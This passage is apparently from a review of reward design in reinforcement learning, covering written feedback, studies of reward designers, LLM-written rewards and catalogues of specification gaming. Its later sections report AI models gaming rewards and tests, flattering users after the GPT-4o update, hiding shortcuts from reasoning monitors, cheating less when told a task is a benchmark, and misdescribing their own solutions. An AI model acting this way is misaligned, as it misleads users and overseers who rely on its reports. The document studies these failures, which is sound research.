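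According to GPT-5, the verifier located errors correctly 8% of the time early in training and 68% at the end. Zhang and colleagues argue that bad critiques are harmless, because if every restarted attempt fails, all the credits are zero. But if a restarted attempt reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, the generator learns that reasoning too. With an untrained verifier, the score was 75.2%, so poor critiques helped little but did no measurable harm.

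### Adding up the criteria

Rubrics are between a single score and a written critique, but adding up the judge's verdicts loses two kinds of information.

A single number leaves out information about how to improve. With the rubric described in the introduction, an accurate but incomplete answer and a complete but inaccurate one can both score 0.5. If these are the only two attempts, GRPO gives both a credit of zero. Calculating credit separately for each criterion and then adding the results also gives zero, because they cancel out. A model that could read the verdict on each criterion might write an answer that is both accurate and complete. Alternatively, the designer could apply each criterion's score only to the sentences it concerns.

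The sum also doesn't show which criterion got worse as another improved. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate people. In one task, two characters with private goals talk for up to 20 turns, and a judge scores them on seven dimensions, including believability, reaching the goal and keeping secrets. The model got worse at keeping secrets over the course of GRPO training on a single combined reward.

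Their alternative, DITTO, has the model write a second version after reading the judge's comments on each dimension, then trains the model on both versions with GRPO. This preserved secret-keeping better. Over ten tasks, DITTO averaged 0.726 and ordinary GRPO averaged 0.678, though ordinary GRPO did better on two.

DITTO still uses a scalar reward, so the comments changed what the model learned without changing how training scored it. If revealing a secret gains 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 3 for secrecy, revealing it scores 1 point higher under either method. A designer who considers secrecy essential has chosen the wrong weights. Doubling the weight on secrecy would make keeping the secret score higher, and so would giving any leak a total of zero. Both changes still produce a single number, though the second is not a weighted sum.

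### A misstated goal or slow teaching

Most of these results cannot show that a scalar reward is unable to specify the goal, because the same kind of scalar is used to compare the methods. When Song and colleagues' model finds 90.5% of the shortest paths and the GRPO model finds 38.5%, the pass-or-fail reward already ranks the first model higher, so GRPO failed to optimize an objective that was correct. Written feedback also did better in the same paper's creative-writing tests, but even those use a score from 1 to 10 given by a language model.

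To show that the reward misstates the goal, we would need a case where people clearly prefer one behaviour but the scalar reward is no higher for it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same score as one that gives many different correct answers. A designer who wants variety cannot fix this by rewarding some answers more, for the same reason that no reward could make the delivery robot's random plan the only optimal one. Critiques of one answer at a time would also miss this difference, so the critic or the reward function would have to evaluate several answers together.

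The size of the advantage from teaching with words is also uncertain. The largest gains came with a critic about 30 times the size of the learner. When the same judge supplied both words and scores, the difference was 0.3 points. STRIDE and TANGO, which had verifiers of nearly equal accuracy, differed by 3.2 points on MATH500, but STRIDE also restarts failed solutions. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole pattern to the critic.

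Written feedback also leaves open how to weigh one fault against another. When a model revises an answer after a mixed critique, it makes that trade-off inside the network, where a designer cannot read it directly as they could a list of weights. A scalar check on the final result limits the damage from bad advice, but only if the model cannot tamper with it.

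## Studies of people who write rewards or supply preferences

A designer can read a list of weights and still not know what they will make an agent do. Several studies have looked at this problem by examining published rewards, watching practitioners write new ones, and comparing their work with that of language models. For rewards learned from people's judgments, another question is whether the same person would give the same judgment a week later.

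### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten in detail, writing to their authors for missing information. Eight of the ten used shaping without explaining which part of the reward was shaping and which was the goal. Knox and colleagues also developed eight general checks for reward functions and applied them to the published ones. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

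| Check | What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, not for its results | A penalty for changing lanes, even to get away from an erratic driver |
| Order of preference | Two trips that people and the reward rank differently | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | The reward accepts more risk than people would | Driving scores higher than parking at a crash rate nobody would accept |
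| Loopholes | A bad habit that earns more than the same trip without it | A racing car stays in the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no term | Passengers' comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | One penalty for collisions and another for repair costs |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the agent learned well | All eight teams that described their process |
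| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, time step or stopping conditions | Nine of the ten papers |

To check how the reward functions in ten papers rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the papers, and in seven the crash scored higher. For example, if a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 3 for a crash, crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked earns 0. The study's calculations ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. In this example, discounting would favour the crash even more, because the penalty comes after the progress.

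The check on risk uses an indifference point, which is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. This reward ranks the three correctly. If a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving is exactly as good as parking when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. The sixth trip ends halfway, so on a 10-kilometre route the car covers 5.5 × 10 = 55 kilometres per crash. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often than that should be on the road. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to set the crash at about −100,000.

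None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but with a gap this large the exact number hardly matters. (One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

In both examples above, a completed trip earns the most reward, so a perfect driver would never crash. The results therefore do not mean that the trained cars preferred crashing. The fault matters because real agents are imperfect, and the reward then determines whether a fast, risky policy ranks above a slow, careful one. A realistic crash penalty might teach an agent early in training never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the agent improves.

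All these rewards could register a crash, and a single number was enough to penalise it properly, so the designers' mistake was in the weights they chose. However, the newest of the nine papers is from 2020, and the review covers academic research, not the rewards companies use in cars on public roads.

### Scoring moments instead of totals

Knox and colleagues object to changing the goal just because an agent learns better with a different one. They accept changes when the agent's behaviour reveals something the designer had overlooked, as it did for the Gran Turismo team. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. They then watched 30 people design a reward function.

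The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A correct answer is easy to write:

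| State | Correct reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

This participant reasoned that having neither need is best, having both is worst, and being only hungry is better than being only thirsty. That ranking is reasonable for each moment, but the algorithm adds the rewards up. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent becomes thirsty just after its first meal. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food and 1 for the meal, then loses 9 on the walk back, for a total of −5.3. Staying at the water and drinking earns 0.3 on most steps, so the optimal policy is to drink forever and never eat.

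Booth and colleagues consider this way of thinking the main cause of the faulty rewards. 83% of participants set rewards by judging how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Adding the participants' scores to the correct reward as shaping potentials would have left the optimal policy unchanged, but using them as the whole reward often changed it. When the food and water were close together, 25 of the 30 rewards had the right optimal policy. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 did, which means 53% of participants failed to express the task. Nearly everyone (97%) used some shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the correct reward without it.

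The researchers also report that 68% of participants (15 of 22) overfitted their reward, meaning they tuned it to one algorithm at the expense of others. The 22 exclude people who tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even in the easy layouts. One participant tried a reward with which a standard algorithm kept the agent fed for a total of about 138,000 steps during training, then submitted one with which the same algorithm kept it fed for about 1,000.

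The test for overfitting was lenient, though. It counted participants as overfitting if a reward function they had discarded did better than the one they kept with at least one of three standard algorithms, even by as little as four steps per 200-step episode. Participants were also competing for a bonus based on their own choice of algorithm, so they had good reason to tune the reward function to it.

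A separate experiment without participants gives stronger evidence that a reward's usefulness depends on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a ranking with a correlation of only 0.11 to the original, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, but that change can also alter which behaviour is optimal, as it did in the pit example. A researcher who tunes a reward to one algorithm and then uses it to compare several is therefore likely to favour that algorithm.

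The participants, mostly students, each had an hour to work on a single toy problem. More experienced designers might do better. But the goal was already written down, which is rare for complex tasks.

### Tools for checking a reward

Many participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts but not the hard ones. This supports the idea behind inverse reward design, that a written reward is evidence about what the designer wants only in the settings the designer considered. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same idea to decide what a designer should look at next:

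1. The designer chooses weights that produce good driving on a few simulated roads.
2. The program works out which true rewards are consistent with those weights.
3. It searches for a new road on which the designer's response would best narrow down the possibilities.
4. The designer watches the car on that road and revises the weights.

In a study with 14 robotics experts, showing designers roads chosen by a program led to fewer driving violations on new roads than showing them random roads or the most crowded ones. Crowded roads tended to repeat problems that the designers had already fixed, while one road with only two other cars revealed a crash. The program also found near misses that the researchers' list of violations didn't cover. All the experts came from the researchers' own institution, and the study used a simple driving model in which other drivers never changed speed.

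Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score that designers can calculate before training anything. An expert compares pairs of examples, and the designer checks whether the reward ranks each pair the same way. Without ties, the score, which they call the trajectory alignment coefficient, is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

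One driving reward gives 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The reward's ranking matches theirs on five of the six pairs, and its score, matches minus mismatches divided by the number of pairs, is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

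Setting the value of a crash to −100 lowers the risky car's return to −1 and raises the score to a perfect 1. But on a 10-kilometre route, this reward still favours driving with one crash every 105 kilometres. The score can reveal a fault only if the examples include a pair that exposes it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend using examples that differ widely.

In a test of the score on the food-and-water task, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two ready-made rewards. They chose correctly 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. The "expert" ranking came from the true task measure, so it contained no human error.

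A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a harder task with real human judgments. In it, 11 practitioners set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone could see, pair by pair, whether their weights agreed with an expert's preferences, but only six also saw the overall score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The participants who saw the score also reported a 30% lower workload.

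The second group had five people, and its average has a standard error of 0.20, which implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, so the score didn't save much work either. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the score. In three simulated tasks, this worked at least as well as the standard way of learning from comparisons.

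W. Bradley Knox, Peter Stone or both co-wrote all these studies of designers except He and Dragan's, and two of those studies use the same grid. Other groups have not yet repeated the findings on different tasks.

### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can now do the trial and error themselves. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots:

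1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward programs.
2. The system trains an agent on each one and measures how well it does the task.
3. GPT-4 receives the best program, with a summary of how each term in the reward changed during training.
4. It writes 16 new versions, and the cycle repeats.

Eureka tried 400 rewards for each task, over five searches of five rounds each. Ma and colleagues report that it outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. That figure includes ties: in their more detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the expert-written rewards on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, for a total of 24 of 29. Without the summary of individual terms, the average score on the first set fell by 28.6%.

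The researchers who created the tasks wrote the human rewards. The training settings had been tuned to suit those rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could try hundreds of rewards and select among them using the same measure that determined the final result. Booth and colleagues warn about this kind of tuning to one algorithm, which Eureka did on a much larger scale.

Eureka did better on every task in that test when it started from a human reward than when it started from nothing, and it also did better than the human reward itself. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. The food-and-water study fits this explanation.

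Eureka needs someone to supply a measure of success, so it mostly solves the problem of learning efficiently towards a known goal. When that measure is incomplete, people still have to give feedback. In one test, people watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what should change. Most of the 20 users who compared the old and new gaits preferred the new one, which was slower but more stable.

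Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), in *REvolve*, argue that Eureka faces a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who could write a good measure of success could write a good reward. This is too strong for a task like opening a door, where success is easy to check but too rare at first to learn from. It is more convincing for driving, where good behaviour is hard to define. In their system, people compare pairs of videos and tick boxes for what they liked or disliked. GPT-4 then modifies the more successful rewards or combines parts of two. A separate group of people judged the final agents, with these results on the Elo scale used to rate chess players:

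| Source of the reward | Driving | Humanoid running | Opening a door by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human driver) | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Human expert | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The expert-written rewards came last in all three tasks. On the usual Elo scale, the 178-point gap in driving means people would prefer the REvolve agent to the expert's about 74% of the time. But the small gap between REvolve and the human driver is misleading. When Hazra and colleagues trained a new agent with the same reward in heavier traffic, it lasted 135 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000. They suspect the agent's vision system failed to detect oncoming cars, in which case the reward did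 not cause the failure. Training required so many resources that they repeated each experiment only twice.

Human designers do better than language models in some comparisons. *Eureka* and *REvolve* mostly tested movement, while *PCGRLLM* (2025) compared rewards for generating game levels. Language models did better when the goal was mainly about spatial layout, and people did better when the goal combined several conditions. *PCGRLLM* attributes this to people being better at balancing competing objectives, and recommends that a model draft the reward and a person adjust it.

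Later systems have improved the search, but according to *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), the model must still infer which incentive caused a failure. That paper's method gives the model direct measurements of which actions the reward favours. *Eureka* and *REvolve* both used 2023 versions of GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models. Their results therefore probably understate how well a model can now write reward code, although even a better model needs information about what the designer wants.

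### People who change their answers

Asking people to compare examples avoids the need to write a formula, but it relies on their answers reflecting something stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested whether they do by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including the years of life they would gain, their number of dependants, their past drinking and their criminal record.

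Each session had 60 such choices, and the sessions were up to three days apart. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Someone answering by coin toss would do so about 34% to 38% of the time. People were most consistent when nearly every detail favoured the same patient.

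A changed answer could mean that the person's values had changed or just that their attention had lapsed. To separate these, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, which estimated how much weight the person gave to each detail. They then measured how often the models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs of patients, after correcting for agreement by chance. If only the answers are unstable, the person may be applying the same values inconsistently. If the models also differ, the values themselves may have changed. Splitting participants at the median on both measures gives four groups:

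| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the most important details |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Same, but started with more details |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many details, with little change in their weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many details, with large changes in their weights |

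The separation is only partial. Each model learns from only 60 answers, so someone who answers carelessly will produce different fitted weights each time, even if their values never change. This may explain why the two measures of stability are strongly correlated (0.65), and why many more people were unstable on both than on just one. The fitted models diverged only slightly more when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time).

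Even the 20% figure could arise without any change in values. The standard model of human comparisons, which most reward models use, gives each option a fixed score and predicts that people will sometimes choose the lower-scoring one. If two patients' scores differ by 1.39, it predicts that people will choose the lower-scoring patient 20% of the time, however often they are asked. A better test for changing values would compare repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, since people's values are unlikely to change within one sitting. The study's design allows this comparison, but its main measure combines both kinds of repeat.

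Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a designer cannot tell from choices alone why someone's way of choosing changed. A person who uses fewer details in later sessions may be tired, in which case the designer should prefer the earlier answers, or may have worked out what matters most, in which case the later answers are better. The researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

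Giving less weight to old data, as Son and colleagues do, helps if people's values have changed. If their answers are merely noisy, it throws away useful data, and averaging over more answers works better. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For most training sessions, errors for the unstable group also increased with the number of questions since training.

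The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices over at most two weeks. Doctors making real decisions might be more consistent, and people's values might change more over several years. Only about a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

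## Reports from systems in training and use

Researchers and companies discovered many of the best-known reward failures while working on something else. Reports of these failures show what happens outside a planned test, but they usually lack the controls needed to identify the cause.

### The boat race

The boat-racing agent from the introduction comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing video games and used the game's score as the reward. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, although most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats.

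The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. Even so, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could earn by completing the course normally.

These scores rule out a simple failure to learn. The reward ranked finishing the race below circling, so the reward was wrong.

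A single number could have ranked them correctly. The designers could have rewarded progress along the track, as the Gran Turismo team did, or rewarded each target only once. The second option is a Markov reward only if the state records which targets the boat has already hit. Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies, including human demonstrations, human feedback and a reward inferred from many similar games, but did not report testing them on the boat. They also warned that if driving off the road is penalized only lightly in most racing games, an agent using the last remedy might infer that it is harmless where the consequences are more serious.

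### Flawed scores and flawed environments

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report in *Specification gaming* that they had collected about 60 such cases. They class the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. The targets were indeed not potential-based, because a potential-based reward would give endless circling no advantage over other behaviour. But a shaping reward is added to help an agent learn, whereas the targets were the game's own scoring system, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect the goal.

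In another of their cases, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching it, so the arm flipped the block upside down. To rule this out, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face and that its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block. These conditions fit easily into a single number, but designers can easily forget one.

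Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, present 26 more detailed accounts, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. They separate flawed rewards from flawed environments, where the reward may be reasonable but the agent finds a way around the challenge. Some of their cases are:

| Flaw | Task | What earned reward | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Battles in the video game StarCraft II | Damage to enemy units or their shields | Let the shields regrow, then shot them down again |
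| Reward | Grasping an object with a robot claw | Approval from a person watching video | Held the claw between the camera and the object |
| Reward | Exploring the video game Pokémon Red | Screens unlike those seen before | Stayed near moving water and flowers |
| Environment | Hide-and-seek in a simulator | Staying hidden, or finding the hiders | Hiders ran away forever, carrying a wall as cover |
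| Environment | Battles in StarCraft II | Defeating the other team | Left the area so that the game's built-in AI took over |
| Environment | Evolving an electronic circuit | A steady signal at 25 kHz | Amplified radio waves from nearby computers |

The shield exploit comes from the same mistake as the circling bicycle. Suppose an enemy unit has 60 hit points and 40 shield points, and the agent earns one point of reward for each point it removes. Destroying the unit at once earns 100, while shooting down its shield ten times earns 400 and leaves it alive to earn more from. If the reward also subtracted a point for every shield point that regrew, repeating the cycle would gain nothing, apart from a small effect of discounting. The designers had chosen the wrong formula, and they could have corrected it while keeping the reward a single number.

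In the grasping task, the evaluators had too little information because they saw the claw from only one angle. The researchers kept the same kind of human feedback but added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The Pokémon agent needed only a higher threshold for what counted as a new screen.

Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of flaw are not sharply distinct. The StarCraft team stopped the built-in AI from taking over by changing what happened at the boundary. If the team had instead penalised the agents for leaving, Dharna and colleagues would have called the problem a flawed reward, so the classification depends partly on the repair. In the terms used earlier, the reward lacked information about how the outcome came about, since a victory counted the same whether the agents or the built-in AI was in command.

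The circuit is a similar case. Its score measured stability over two milliseconds, only 50 cycles at the target frequency. An oscilloscope then showed that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. A longer measurement would probably have exposed this, although the search might then have found a circuit that relied on some other outside signal.

#### A reward that may have been right

At a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of pursuing the game's main quest. Dharna and colleagues say that these agents optimised the game score, which was a poor substitute for progress. But the score also rewards going deeper into the dungeon. If completing the quest scores more than killing monsters near the entrance, the agents failed to optimise their reward, as did the agent that kept falling into the +5 pit.

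Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. This is true by definition for any case of specification gaming, but reports often omit the comparison needed to show that a case qualifies.

#### Rules that hide other solutions

Unexpected behaviour is sometimes useful. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won a game with a move that broke the conventions of expert play, and professionals have since adopted ideas from such programs. If its designers had penalised unconventional moves, AlphaGo might not have played that move.

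Hand-built rules can hide solutions in this way. In a standard test for simulated walking robots, the episode ends if the robot's torso drops too low, which saves computation and makes learning easier. One team removed this rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible. The robot fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, hardly touching the ground with its feet. Whether this is a discovery or a failure depends on whether the designer wanted movement or walking. The original rule had settled that question outside the reward.

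#### What the catalogues leave out

Neither collection shows how common such failures are. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many training runs took place and how carefully researchers checked them. Researchers are also more likely to report a surprising failure than a dull one.

People also had to notice these failures before they could report them. The StarCraft researchers saw the reward rising and thought training was going well until they watched what the agents did. Suppose obvious and subtle failures are equally common, but people notice 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. A catalogue would then contain nine obvious failures for every subtle one. Obvious failures such as agents circling in boats may be overrepresented for this reason.

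### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI started to reverse it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

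OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

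A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.645 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Two changes that each raise the weight on approval by 0.15 are safe separately but favour flattery when combined, so a developer who tests them one at a time will miss the problem.

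The cause is less certain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not give the weights or the results of removing one change at a time. The explanation is plausible, since Williams and colleagues found that training on ratings from simulated users can produce similar behaviour.

OpenAI's checks before the release also failed. The new model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal, because a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

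OpenAI was already collecting several signals and still had to weight them, so the case doesn't show that a single number was the problem. But keeping the signals separate during testing might have helped if approval was rising while the primary signal fell.

OpenAI first changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, then restored the previous version of the model. These steps limited the damage but did not test whether better reward weights would have prevented it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users later regret, but Carroll and colleagues warn in their theory of changing preferences that a longer horizon also rewards slower ways of influencing what users want.

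### A penalty for the wrong thing

A reward can also fail when a penalty applies to the wrong part of a model's output. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

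Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

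If shortcuts became more common at the same rate as those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. On this assumption, the 61% drop reflects a change in wording much more than a change in behaviour.

A larger penalty would not have solved the problem. Suppose a shortcut earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and the model loses 2 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut:

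| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned | −1 |
| Honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 |

Raising the penalty lowers only the first figure, so the unmentioned shortcut remains the best option. For honesty to be the better option, the penalty has to depend on the shortcut itself, as Li and Shi's penalties depend on the commands a model runs. That requires a way to recognise the shortcut in the solution. A single number could include such a penalty, so the problem is again missing information.

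Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The comparison is not evidence that it also caused the 26% rise, because a model can learn more shortcuts during training without such a penalty.

### Reasoning models that game their instructions

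All these reports describe particular incidents. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, instead measured how often finished models exploit a flawed task. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers gave them eight kinds of task in which an unintended action scores well. For example:

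- A customer-service model should send every customer a link for rating the conversation. It can raise its ratings by withholding the link from angry customers.
- A sales model is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter. It can reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale.
- A model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty. It can pass a loose check by inventing a summary.
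- A programming model has to pass a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer.

Every leading model in the study exploited the flaw at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

#### The effect of reinforcement learning

The researchers also compared four pairs of models whose weights are public. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning. The second model gamed its task more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 32% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 13.2%. The smallest increase was for the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models.

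On average, the rate rose by 43% in the settings without programming and roughly quadrupled in the programming ones, a rise of 301%. Developers often use programming problems for this kind of training, so the models may have learned similar exploits there. But some of the increase may come from greater ability. The earlier models had trouble making progress in settings such as the one with the empty file, so they may have appeared honest because they could not get far enough to cheat.

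The researchers had no access to the leading models' training tasks, so they could not tell whether the models had earned reward for similar exploits or had picked up a more general style of reasoning. We therefore can't tell from these results whether any particular reward function was at fault, or whether a better scalar reward would have prevented the behaviour.

#### Conditions that change the rate

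Longer reasoning had a small effect. All six models in this comparison gamed their tasks more often at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the rate. The two Claude models gamed their tasks at or near their highest rates with no reasoning.

Letting models decline tasks they could not do helped in some cases. When told to skip any such task, Grok 4 invented the missing summary 7% of the time, and every other model did so less than 3% of the time. A similar option to give up on the programming problems worked less well. Across the three settings with an impossible task, it greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but had no effect on gaming by the other models or slightly increased it.

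The researchers also tried instructions that forbade the specific exploit. These almost eliminated invalid sales but made less difference in programming. Like a penalty for a named side effect, such an instruction works only for exploits the designer has thought of.

Some of the measured gaming is open to dispute. A programmer told to pass every test, including a faulty one, might reasonably think the customer wants exactly that. The researchers concede that some tasks may be ambiguous, but point out that in most settings at least one model had a low rate of gaming. The customer-service measure also has a slight upward bias. It takes the rate at which a model withholds the link from angry customers, subtracts the rate for friendly ones, and counts any negative result as zero. A model that treats both groups alike will therefore sometimes get a positive score by chance but never a negative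 one.

#### Newer models

Companies have since replaced most of these models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Early results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) are consistent with that report. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across a set of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5.

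On one task, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the same statement to the prompt barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 sometimes recognises a test without being told, its rate in ordinary use could be higher than its benchmark rate. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a standard programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

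These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. They also show that a reader can easily miss cheating. When the automatic grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's attempts, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. On closer inspection, the numbers in those descriptions differed from the ones in its code.
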